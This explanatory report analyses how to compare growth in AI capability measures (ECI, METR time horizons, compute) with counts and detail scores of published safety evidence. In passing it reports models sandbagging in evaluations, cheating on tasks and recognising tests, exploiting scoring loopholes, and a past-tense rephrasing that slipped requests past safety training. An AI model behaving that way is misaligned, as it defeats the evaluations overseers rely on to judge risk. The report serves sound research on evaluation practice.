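# Capability-to-safety evidence ratios: measuring whether published AI safety evidence keeps pace with capabilities

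## The question and the terms it needs

Companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, usually publish test results when they release a new one. Many of these results come from benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks that different developers can run on their own models, so readers can compare companies' scores. Developers rarely report scores on shared safety benchmarks. According to *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the yearly AI Index from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), almost all leading developers report scores on capability benchmarks such as MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and SWE-bench (real bugs from software projects), but reporting on "responsible AI" benchmarks "remains sparse".

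An empty cell in Stanford's "responsible AI" tables is not always a missing safety result, because the category also covers fairness, privacy and factual accuracy. Developers also run safety tests of their own design and publish many of them, but not in a form that lets anyone compare companies. Some tests are never made public, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* says that the leading developers are disclosing less than they did. The sparse tables therefore don't settle whether safety evidence is scarce, but they raise the question of whether published evidence about safety grows as fast as published evidence about capability. Answering that question first requires defining what counts as each kind of evidence.

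### Four kinds of test

A *capability test* measures what an AI model can do, much as asking an apprentice locksmith to fit a new lock tests his skill. SWE-bench is one example.

A *dangerous-capability test* measures whether a model could do something harmful if someone used it that way, or if it were inclined to. Testers can run one without suspecting that the model has such an inclination. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped to write, gives the example of testing whether a model can aid a cyberattack.

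A *propensity test* measures how often a model misbehaves when nothing forces it to. Here the owner leaves cash on the kitchen table of a house where the apprentice is working and counts how often some goes missing. A tester can similarly give a model a programming task with a loophole in the scoring and count how often the model exploits it.

A *safeguard test* measures how much effort it takes to defeat a protection against misuse. The firm has a rule that nobody opens a door for a caller without proof of address. To test it, the owner pays a friend to phone with one sad story after another and counts the calls until the apprentice breaks the rule. Some protections on AI models have taken very little effort to defeat. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which putting a harmful request into the past tense was enough to get it past a model's safety training.

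A refusal and a lack of knowledge can produce the same low score, so it is easy to confuse a safeguard test with a test of dangerous capability. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, an article from the research organisation FAR.AI, therefore argues that companies should publish results from before and after they add protections. It applies the idea to four models, including OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with thresholds of 60% accuracy for capability and 20% for compliance with harmful requests. FAR.AI had no access to the unprotected versions and used a set of chemistry questions as a proxy. The thresholds are arbitrary, as the article acknowledges, so the results reveal little about those four models. Reporting capability and compliance separately is still useful, because a model with high accuracy and low compliance is safe only for as long as its refusals hold, and a single combined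 score would hide that.

A model can also score low by sandbagging, which means performing worse in evaluations than in other settings. Bengio and colleagues report experiments in which models did this. A model that fails a dangerous-capability test may therefore lack the skill, refuse to use it, or perform below its ability.

### Mitigations and the documents that describe them

A *mitigation* is any measure that lowers the risk from a model, such as training it to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring its use, or restricting who can access it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) sensibly requires a mitigation to reduce the likelihood or severity of harm. Insurance doesn't qualify, since it only moves the cost of the harm to someone else.

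Most of the evidence is in *system cards*, the documents in which developers describe a model and its test results at release. Some developers call them model cards. Bengio and colleagues describe publishing one as common practice, whereas Ziosi and colleagues call adoption uneven and add that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. Both can be right, because a company may publish a card for every model and still leave out the part that matters most for risk. The results in a card are mostly *first-party*, meaning the developer ran the tests; tests by anyone else are *third-party*.

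A *frontier safety framework* is a developer's published policy on what it will do as its models become more dangerous. It names *capability thresholds*, levels of dangerous capability at which the developer must have stronger mitigations in place. According to Bengio and colleagues, the OpenAI framework in force in 2025 had two thresholds. If a model reached "High", OpenAI had to have safeguards and security controls in place, and if it reached "Critical", OpenAI had to halt further development until specified protections were ready. Twelve companies published or updated frameworks in 2025, and their thresholds differ considerably.

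### More evidence, stronger evidence, enough evidence

People who ask whether safety evidence is keeping up may have any of these questions in mind:

- *Amount*: is there more safety evidence than before?
- *Strength*: does each piece of it show more than such a piece used to?
- *Sufficiency*: is there enough for the risk that the model poses now?

The amount, strength and sufficiency of evidence can change independently. Suppose a developer runs ten tests of whether last year's model could help a novice make a biological weapon. The model fails all ten, and the developer publishes the failures as its reason for thinking the release safe. This year the same team uses the same methods to run twenty such tests on a new model, which passes most of them. The amount of evidence has doubled and its strength is about the same, but it is no longer sufficient. The ten failures supported an *inability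 argument*, the argument that a model is safe because tests show it cannot do the harmful thing, but the new results do not. The developer now needs safeguard tests to show that a novice could not get this help from the model, and it has published none.

Something close to this happened in 2025, when several developers released new models with extra safeguards because, Bengio and colleagues report, testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. That doubt was enough to end the inability argument without proof that a model had crossed the threshold, and the case for release then rested on the safeguards. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* quotes an evaluations researcher, Buck Shlegeris, who expects inability arguments to fail generally within a year.

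The amount and strength of evidence can also move in opposite directions. A developer might drop eight old multiple-choice tests and publish two careful trials involving human participants instead. The count would fall, even though most people who care about the risk would prefer the two trials.

### What the ratio means

A *capability-to-safety evidence ratio* divides published evidence of capability by published evidence of safety:

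R = C / S

C and S can stand for the amount of evidence or for its growth over some period. If they are amounts, a rising ratio means that safety evidence is falling behind. For example, if developers publish 40 capability results and 10 safety results in one year, and 60 and 12 in the next, R rises from 4 to 5 even though safety evidence grew. Only the change in R is informative, because nobody knows how many safety results ought to go with each capability result. If C and S are growth rates, the same figures give 50% divided by 20%, or 2.5, and any value above 1 means that safety evidence is falling behind.

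The ratio can address the amount, strength or sufficiency of the evidence, depending on what goes into S. A plain count of results measures amount. Weighting each result by its quality makes S reflect strength too. To address sufficiency, S has to be something like *coverage*, the share of a stated list of tests or risks, drawn up for the current model, for which someone has published a result.

The choice of denominator matters a great deal. Suppose the developer with the twenty weapons tests also increased its capability evidence by half that year. With a plain count in the denominator, the ratio falls by a quarter, which looks like an improvement. But if the analyst counts only results that could support releasing the new model, S is zero and the ratio is undefined.

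For that reason the ratio is best thought of as a family of measures. It is not an established statistic. A web search for the name and a topic search of research preprints turned up no work that uses it, but neither search covered variants of the name, and someone may well have computed a similar quantity under another name.

*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), the closest work by name, reviews 373 studies on the testing and safety of language models, but the gap in its title is between a score and the property that the score is supposed to represent. When developers optimise for a benchmark or a training reward signal, the score can improve while the property stays the same. The paper also audits the public evidence on ten models and concludes that analysts should report capability, behaviour under attack and the developer's disclosures separately rather than combine them into one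 safety score. This conclusion counts against any single ratio. Ulurmak and Kurban reached it partly because they found no multidimensional safety protocol that organisations applied consistently across the models they examined. Each organisation had its own threat models, limits on the number of attack attempts and criteria for success, so two published safety results may not be comparable. This is a decisive objection to publishing a ratio alone, but a weaker one to publishing it alongside its components, because readers can then see which of them changed.

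### Two earlier "gaps"

The worry behind the capability-to-safety evidence ratio is older than that name. In November 2024, *The Evals Gap*, by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for dangerous behaviour, labelled it the "evals gap". "Evals" here are safety evaluations of the most capable models, and the gap is the difference in number and quality between the evaluations that exist and those needed to make rigorous claims about safety.

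Apollo expected the gap to widen unless someone acted, for reasons that still hold up. A more capable model can do more things, so there is more to test. GPT-4, for example, had far more uses than GPT-2. The tests also become harder to build. Question-and-answer tests were once enough for most purposes, but a model that can act on a computer needs long, realistic tasks, and one good suite can take a small team several months. Costs have since risen as Apollo feared, at least in cybersecurity. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, described a request for a harder version of a popular test. To build it responsibly, his team would have to buy knowledge of unpublished software flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where governments also bid.

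Apollo's evidence for low coverage was weaker than its reasoning. It relied on conversations with developers, academics and government testers, which it acknowledged were not structured interviews. Apollo also had an interest in the conclusion, since it builds evaluations and was calling for more funding to build them. But others without that interest came to a similar view. The funder Open Philanthropy judged that capability evaluations were "not on track for the role they are expected to play".

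The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published that February, also describes an "evaluation gap", but the term has a different meaning there. Bengio and colleagues use it for the difference between how a model performs in tests before release and how it behaves in the world afterwards. Benchmark scores often overstate how useful a model will be in practice, because real work is messier than a test, and the same tests can also miss dangers. In one study they cite, models trained to sound warm and empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models.

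So Apollo was mostly asking about sufficiency, and Bengio and colleagues about strength. Progress on one need not help the other. Funders could close much of Apollo's gap by paying for hundreds of new evaluations, but if these predicted real behaviour as badly as the old ones, the gap in the 2026 report would be just as wide. Later writers tend to use the 2026 sense. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, on the OECD's AI policy site, takes the phrase from that report and describes an emerging consensus that the gap needs to be closed promptly.

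By July 2026, some testers had told Axios that they now got days with a new model before its release instead of weeks, and that they often had to share one rate-limited connection with other testing groups, which left little room for large or thorough evaluations. These are a few testers' accounts, not a survey. In the same article, Lawrence Chan, formerly of the evaluation organisation METR, said that models are cheating more in tests and learning to recognise when they are being tested, so even a finished evaluation may reveal less about how the model will behave in use.

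## Choosing a measure of capability growth

Computing the ratio requires a numerical measure of capability. The usual candidates are the score on one benchmark, an index that combines many benchmarks, the length of software or hacking task that a model can finish, and the amount of computation used to train it. These measures can give very different comparisons of the same two models, and some don't allow the arithmetic that the ratio needs.

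### Benchmarks and the index built from them

A single benchmark is the easiest measure to understand, and it suits safety evidence about one skill. For example, an analyst could compare tests of chemical-weapons safeguards with scores on a chemistry benchmark to see whether the tests are keeping up. But the comparison is useful only for a short time. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that benchmarks tend to reach *saturation* within one to three years, meaning that models score too high for the test to distinguish between them.

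Scores can mislead even before then. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the score of model m on benchmark b with this equation:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

A model's benchmark score can be written as σ(α(C − D)), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%, with 50% when capability equals difficulty. Suppose a developer's models start at that point and improve by four equal steps of 1/α. The score rises from 50% to 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. Progress on the benchmark appears to slow, even though capability increases by the same amount at each step.

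The equation also offers a way around the problem. If some models have taken both an easy and a hard benchmark, their results show how much harder the second one is, which makes it possible to compare models that have taken only one of the two. Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which put every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty on one scale. Epoch AI keeps a regularly updated version, the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), which it says combines 41 benchmarks. Google DeepMind, whose models the index ranks, funded the paper, and its staff helped write it, but Epoch AI owns the index.

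The ECI suits comparisons with safety evidence that spans many companies and several years, such as a count of everything developers publish, because it covers far more models than any one testing group could run through its own tasks. But it reduces each model to one number, which can hide uneven performance. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the equation predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a benchmark that uses images. A model with one dangerous speciality could therefore have a modest ECI.

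Developers can also tune models to popular benchmarks or report only flattering scores. Epoch AI tries to limit selective reporting by adding results from its own tests and from independent leaderboards. Readers also need to know whose index a score comes from, because Anthropic has an internal version, built mostly on private benchmarks, whose scores are not directly comparable with the public ones, according to notes by hugobowne in *Epoch AI*.

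### Time horizons

METR's measure is easier to picture. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, defined a model's *50% time horizon* as the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR pays skilled people to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. It then has the model attempt the same tasks several times each and fits a curve to the results:

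log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes. Each doubling of t lowers the odds of success by the same factor, which depends on β. The 50% horizon, the value of t at which p is one half, is 2^(α/β).

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works, and models usually finish much faster. The model's chance of success also varies between two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5 on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

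Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, though more recent estimates are closer to four months. The measure is a natural one to compare with evidence about autonomy, such as whether a model could carry out a long piece of sabotage unsupervised or whether monitoring would catch it. It is a poor guide to other subjects. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method elsewhere and found similar exponential trends but very different horizons.

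METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this makes growth in the horizon misleading. Using data OpenAI released about its own research tasks, he finds that the 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. Four months of data from one company are too little to disprove a trend of several years, but they are a reason not to treat growth in the horizon as growth in what models achieve at work.

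The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, applies the same idea to hacking. In its tasks, a model must find and exploit weaknesses in self-contained systems. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It reports the horizon at 80% success, which is always shorter than the 50% horizon METR uses for its headline figures, so the two aren't directly comparable. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's 80% horizon at 16 minutes.

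In November 2025 AISI estimated that the cyber horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, for the period since late 2024. Dropping any single model from the data gave estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, performed well above both trends, and AISI couldn't tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend. Its reading of METR's software data, also at 80% success, gives a doubling time of 4.2 months, so the pace is fairly similar on the two sets of tasks.

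### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. It requires no test, so cheating can't inflate it and it has no maximum score. It can also stand in for capability when nobody has tested a model properly. But it measures what goes into a model, and developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of compute.

METR's review of Anthropic found an acceleration in capabilities that an analyst relying on compute would have missed entirely. METR had access to the company's internal data from August to October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at nearly twice their earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in compute was not the reason. It attributed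 about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in the company's own research, though it called that share very uncertain.

Outsiders can't check the finding. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

### What a percentage means on each scale

A rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius doubles the number but does not make it twice as warm. In Fahrenheit, the same rise is from 50 to 68 degrees, an increase of 36%. The percentage depends on the scale because each scale puts its zero at a convenient point. Comparisons between differences are more reliable. If Tuesday's rise in temperature was twice Monday's in Celsius, it was also twice Monday's in Fahrenheit.

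Statisticians call this an *interval scale*. Time is on a *ratio scale* because zero minutes means no time at all, so half an hour is three times as long as ten minutes in any unit.

The ECI is at best an interval scale. In the equation above, only the difference between capability and difficulty affects the score, so adding the same number to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. The data therefore don't determine the zero point. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 because those numbers were convenient, and it calls absolute values "meaningless by themselves".

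OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Epoch AI's September 2026 table lists them at 150.0 and 155.0, while METR's 50% horizons for them are 214 and 719 minutes.

| Measure | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Apparent growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | 150.0 | 155.0 | 3.3% |
| ECI minus 100 | 50.0 | 55.0 | 10% |
| METR's 50% time horizon | 214 minutes | 719 minutes | 236% (3.4 times as long) |

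Subtracting 100 from both ECI scores triples the calculated growth without changing the models. If published safety evidence grew by 20% over the same six months, dividing capability growth by safety growth would give 0.17 with the ECI, 0.5 with the shifted ECI and 11.8 with the time horizon. Only the last value is above 1, so an analyst's choice of measure could determine whether safety evidence appears to be falling behind.

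Scales in actual use also differ in where they put zero, as in the shift by 100. Ho and colleagues' paper sets zero at the difficulty of a benchmark called WinoGrande. GPT-5 scores 66% higher than the original GPT-4 on that scale, but 19% higher on the ECI.

Differences in the ECI are still usable. Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared. The best score among non-reasoning models rose by 6 points a year. The first rate is 2.3 times the second, and this ratio doesn't depend on where the scale's zero is set. An analyst could also divide the number of safety results published each year by the ECI points gained that year and check whether the ratio falls over time.

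Small gains need careful interpretation because the scores are estimates. With GPT-5 fixed at 150, the 90% interval for Claude Opus 4.6's gain over it is 3.3 to 6.6 points.

The time horizon does have a natural zero, so "3.4 times as long" means the same in minutes or hours. The figure is less certain, because METR changed its method between the two measurements. In January, METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks and re-estimated 14 models on it, including GPT-5. In March it corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered the values of recent models by up to 20%. GPT-5's value of 214 minutes is from before the correction, and Claude Opus 4.6's value of 719 minutes is from after it. If the correction lowered GPT-5's value by the full 20%, the growth would be 4.2 times. With GPT-5's value from the older set of tasks, 137 minutes, it would be 5.2 times. Both values should come from the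 same edition of the estimates wherever possible.

A horizon 3.4 times as long doesn't make a model 3.4 times as capable. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same difficulty. They found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for the models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 both have horizons longer than 30 minutes, where difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, so comparing them is more reliable than comparing two models from 2023 or 2024. Nguyen and Fithian warn that this steady rise may not continue for longer tasks.

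Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI capability has no good scale. He points out that claiming progress is speeding up requires a unit that represents the same amount of improvement everywhere, while every existing measure tracks something related to capability that may exaggerate or understate differences in it. This is a serious problem for the ECI, since Epoch AI says that a ten-point increase should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. It is less of a problem for the time horizon, as long as readers take it literally, as the length of certain software tasks. A ratio that uses the time horizon can show that the length of those tasks grew faster than safety evidence did, but not by how much capability outpaced safety.

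### When models reach the top of the test

A measure can't track capability growth beyond its hardest tasks. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it reported the result as "at least 16 hours" and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it had.

The 16-hour figure is a lower bound. The true horizon is at least 4.5 times GPT-5's, so the capability-to-safety ratio calculated from it is also a lower bound. An analyst who treats 16 hours as an exact measurement will find that the horizon grew by only a third after Claude Opus 4.6, and may report a slowdown that comes entirely from a shortage of long tasks.

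AISI has the same difficulty. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six of its tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, which are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. It does this partly because success rates without a limit are too high for it to calculate a horizon. The limit also keeps the trend comparable over time, but the results understate what an attacker using more tokens could do. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens in its larger simulations of attacks on company networks, and found that performance would probably keep improving beyond that.

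Cheating adds further uncertainty to the highest time horizons. In June 2026, METR gave three values for the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated, and did not consider the figures robust. Suppose a model solves four of the ten longest tasks without cheating, cheats on four and fails two. Its success rate is 80% if cheating counts as success, 40% if it counts as failure and 67% if the evaluator drops those runs. The model's 50% horizon would then be shorter than these tasks if cheating counts as failure, and longer under the other two rules. Comparisons between models should therefore use the same rule for each.

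*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's November update. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker at work that needs judgement. When models had to design new AI evaluations in one test, METR's staff judged none of the results useful. So rapid growth in the time horizon does not yet mean that AI can produce safety tests at the same rate.

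### Matching the measure to the risk

The best measure is growth in the capability that the safety evidence is meant to guard against. For example, an analyst should compare published tests of filters that block hacking requests with growth in hacking ability. A general measure can miss a jump in one field. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a Cyber ECI and found that Mythos Preview was a major advance. According to notes on that analysis at jc-aiwiki, the model was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months.

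Even within cybersecurity, capability benchmarks and safeguards can measure up poorly as a pair when they address different skills. Most of those fifteen benchmarks measure how well a model turns a known flaw into a working attack, so they are a poor match for safeguards meant to stop it from finding new flaws. AISI's network simulations are closer to a real attack, but the networks are small and undefended. Industry is also building harder tests. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) describes one from the testing company Irregular that includes breaking into a restricted network.

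The Cyber ECI also can't show whether hacking ability is growing faster than general ability. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that its method scales each field's scores to the same level as the general index, which removes any difference in growth rates.

None of the broad measures is a good match for biological weapons. METR's tasks are mostly about software, and Epoch AI's separate indices cover mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. An analyst has to rely instead on biology benchmarks and dangerous-capability tests, many of which models have already saturated.

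A specific measure is usually based on fewer tasks, so its growth rate is noisier and it reaches its ceiling sooner. It therefore helps to choose the measure before seeing the results and then repeat the calculation with another one. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, used the ECI for its main analysis and then substituted an index from the company Artificial Analysis. The second index covered only 55% of the papers, but the results for two of the main hypotheses still pointed in the same direction. If a capability-to-safety ratio changes direction after a similar substitution, the change reflects the choice of measure more than the safety evidence.

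## Counting the safety results that developers publish

The other half of the ratio is published safety evidence, and the simplest way to measure it is to count results. Deciding what to count is difficult, and four recent attempts reached very different conclusions because they counted different things.

### How to make a count

The analyst starts by fixing a list of models, using a rule such as "every model these seven companies released in 2025" or "each company's most capable model at the end of the year". "The important models" is not a usable rule, because an analyst who has already read the documents may be tempted to decide that a model without safety results was unimportant.

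The next step is to choose a list of tests. The list can consist of particular benchmarks, in which case a result counts only if the developer ran one of them. It can also consist of subjects, such as resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals), in which case any test of those subjects counts. Results on particular benchmarks are easier to compare between companies, but a list of subjects also covers tests that developers design themselves.

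Then the analyst has to read the documents. A result may be in a system card, a technical report, a blog post or a code repository, under almost any heading. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, found 947 different section names in the documentation they examined, including 52 for sections about evaluation, so a keyword search will miss many results. Saving a dated copy of every page also helps, because pages can disappear. The Chinese developer Z.ai once kept a public list of software flaws that its model GLM-5.3 had found. According to Colville, in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, the list later disappeared from the company's website, where Z.ai now says that future findings will go to state databases.

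For each model and test, the analyst records whether a result exists, how much detail it gives, when it appeared and who ran the test. A second person should code part of the sample independently, since rating the level of detail requires judgement.

### Counting named benchmarks

Stanford HAI used a list of named benchmarks in the responsible-AI chapter of its 2026 index. One table marks which of nine capability benchmarks the developers of seven well-known models reported. Another does the same for nine "responsible AI" benchmarks:

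- BBQ tests for social bias, and SimpleQA for factual accuracy.
- HarmBench and StrongREJECT test whether a model goes along with harmful requests, and Toxic WildChat covers toxic conversations.
- Cybench is a set of hacking exercises, and WMDP asks multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone build a weapon.
- MakeMePay and MakeMeSay test whether a model can manipulate another model into handing over money or saying a particular word.

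Adding up the marks for each model gives these totals:

| Model | Capability benchmarks reported | "Responsible AI" benchmarks reported |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 | 8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6 | 0 |
| Mistral 3 Large | 3 | 1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0 | 0 |
| All seven | 36 of 63 | 5 of 63 |

Developers filled 57% of the capability cells and 8% of the safety cells. Across all seven models, they published 36 capability results and 5 safety results, a ratio of 7.2. The analyst has to pool the models because four of them have no safety results in the table, so calculating their individual ratios would mean dividing by zero.

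With only five results in the denominator, one company can change the ratio a lot. Without Claude Opus 4.5, the ratio would be 28 to 2, or 14. If Google had reported three of the safety benchmarks for Gemini 3, it would be 36 to 8, or 4.5.

The two lists also seem to follow different rules. The capability list is built around benchmarks such as MMLU and SWE-bench Verified, which Stanford HAI describes as the shared standard for reporting capability, so most of its cells are bound to be filled. It is also scored generously, because a result on any of three versions of MMLU fills the MMLU cell. Safety has no such standard, and the safety list includes tests that hardly any developer uses. A fairer comparison would apply one rule to both lists, such as taking the nine capability tests and the nine safety tests that developers report most often.

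More seriously, the list leaves out tests that developers design themselves. Gemini 3 has no safety results in the table, but Mamirov and colleagues describe sections on safety evaluations and frontier safety in Google's documentation for it. Grok 4.1 has none either, although xAI's document on the model covers mainly refusals, resistance to attack, and knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses. For GPT-5, the predecessor of the model in the table, OpenAI reported test attacks by several outside groups, assessments of biological risk, and tests of deception. The seven developers therefore published many more than five safety results.

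Stanford HAI replies that developers rarely disclose such tests through a common set of benchmarks, which makes the results hard to compare, check or follow over time. That is a good reason to use the count as a measure of *comparable* safety evidence. But quoting 36 to 5 as the balance between all published capability and safety evidence misuses the count.

Some empty cells are more worrying than others. Stanford HAI notes that fairness depends on context, so a measure suited to a hiring tool may not work in a clinic. A developer may therefore have a decent reason for skipping BBQ, which also dates from 2021. Refusals and jailbreak resistance are easier to test in the same way on every model, so missing HarmBench and StrongREJECT results are harder to excuse. Only GPT-5.2 has a StrongREJECT result.

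A filled cell isn't always reassuring either. Cybench and WMDP test for dangerous capabilities, so a high score means the model is good at hacking or knows a lot about weapons. Such a result is still safety evidence, because people need to know about the danger, but a developer could publish the same Cybench score to advertise its model's skill. If one of the five safety results were a Cybench score and the analyst moved it to the capability side, the ratio would rise from 7.2 (36 to 5) to 9.3 (37 to 4). The analyst should decide where such tests belong before counting, and count each one once.

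A single year's table also can't show whether safety evidence is falling behind. Stanford HAI reported the same gap in its 2024 and 2025 editions, but measuring a trend requires using the same list of tests for several years, and benchmarks go out of date. Statisticians who track prices have the same problem with their basket of goods, so when they replace it, they price both the old and new baskets in the changeover year.

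An analyst could link the old and new lists through a year that both cover. Suppose the old list gives a ratio of 7.2 in 2026 and 6 in 2027, while the new list gives 4 in 2027 and 5 in 2028. The ratio fell by a sixth on the old list and then rose by a quarter on the new one, for a total rise of 4%. Comparing 7.2 with 5 directly would show a 31% fall, entirely because the list changed.

### Scoring the detail

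Stanford HAI's tables give the same mark to a bare score and a ten-page account of a test. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) grades the amount of detail. It covers 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources, most of them by third parties. Each report is scored from 0 to 3 on each of seven subjects: bias, sensitive content (such as hate speech), unequal performance across groups of people, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content.

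A report scores 0 on a subject if it contains no evaluation, and 1 if it only mentions one vaguely, as in "We check for X". It scores 2 if it gives a concrete result with little explanation, such as a score on a named benchmark, and 3 if it gives enough detail for a reader to understand the result and its context. Two annotators independently scored 390 of the items, and a lead author settled the disagreements they could not resolve in discussion.

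First-party reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations 2.64. Part of the difference probably comes from how the study selected and scored its sources. A developer's report scored zero for every subject it left out. Reuel and colleagues found third-party papers by searching for each subject, so a paper found by searching for bias tests was very likely to contain one. They also kept only peer-reviewed papers, which tend to explain their methods. The 2.64 therefore covers the tests that outsiders chose to run and managed to publish, and leaves out the many models that no outsider tested. Third parties concentrated on popular models from the United States and China.

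The first-party scores over time are more relevant to whether safety evidence is keeping pace. The table gives the average score for each quarter since 2022. Earlier quarters had at most four models each.

| Quarter | Models | All seven subjects | Sensitive content | Environmental costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 Q1 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2022 Q2 | 5 | 1.00 | 1.40 | 2.00 |
| 2022 Q3 | 4 | 1.25 | 1.50 | 2.25 |
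| 2022 Q4 | 7 | 0.61 | 0.86 | 1.43 |
| 2023 Q1 | 4 | 0.82 | 1.75 | 0.75 |
| 2023 Q2 | 11 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| 2023 Q3 | 12 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2023 Q4 | 11 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| 2024 Q1 | 18 | 0.69 | 1.11 | 0.61 |
| 2024 Q2 | 15 | 0.56 | 1.33 | 0.40 |
| 2024 Q3 | 22 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| 2024 Q4 | 19 | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| 2025 Q1 | 14 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| 2025 Q2 | 22 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.27 |
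| 2025 Q3 | 11 | 0.66 | 1.36 | 0.18 |

Weighted by the number of models in each quarter, the average level of detail in developers' reports halved from 0.84 in 2022 to 0.42 in the first three quarters of 2025, with averages of 0.58 in 2023 and 0.55 in 2024. Their models became far more capable over the same period.

About half of that fall comes from environmental costs, which have little to do with whether a model is safe to use. Sensitive content is the closest of the seven subjects to safety evidence, and its yearly average fell less steeply, from 1.12 to 0.81. Its average in the last quarter was the highest since early 2023, though that quarter covers only 11 models. The series is therefore decent evidence that developers report less about their models' effects on society, but weak evidence that they report less about safety.

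The mix of developers also changed over these years, and new companies that publish little would lower the average even if no existing company cut back. Reuel and colleagues checked for this by comparing each company's reporting over time. Meta reported bias tests in detail for OPT and the first two Llama models, but mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent release. Reporting by Google and Anthropic followed a similar pattern.

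In ten interviews with people who work for AI developers, one person said that companies leave out environmental results to avoid looking bad. Another said that companies often run evaluations only if they help sell the product, affect business metrics or are required by law. Sensitive content gets more attention because companies fear for their reputations.

The quarterly figures give an average of 0.56 across all 186 reports, so the average of 0.77 must be based on a different set of sources. That set may include later sources in which developers tested their own models.

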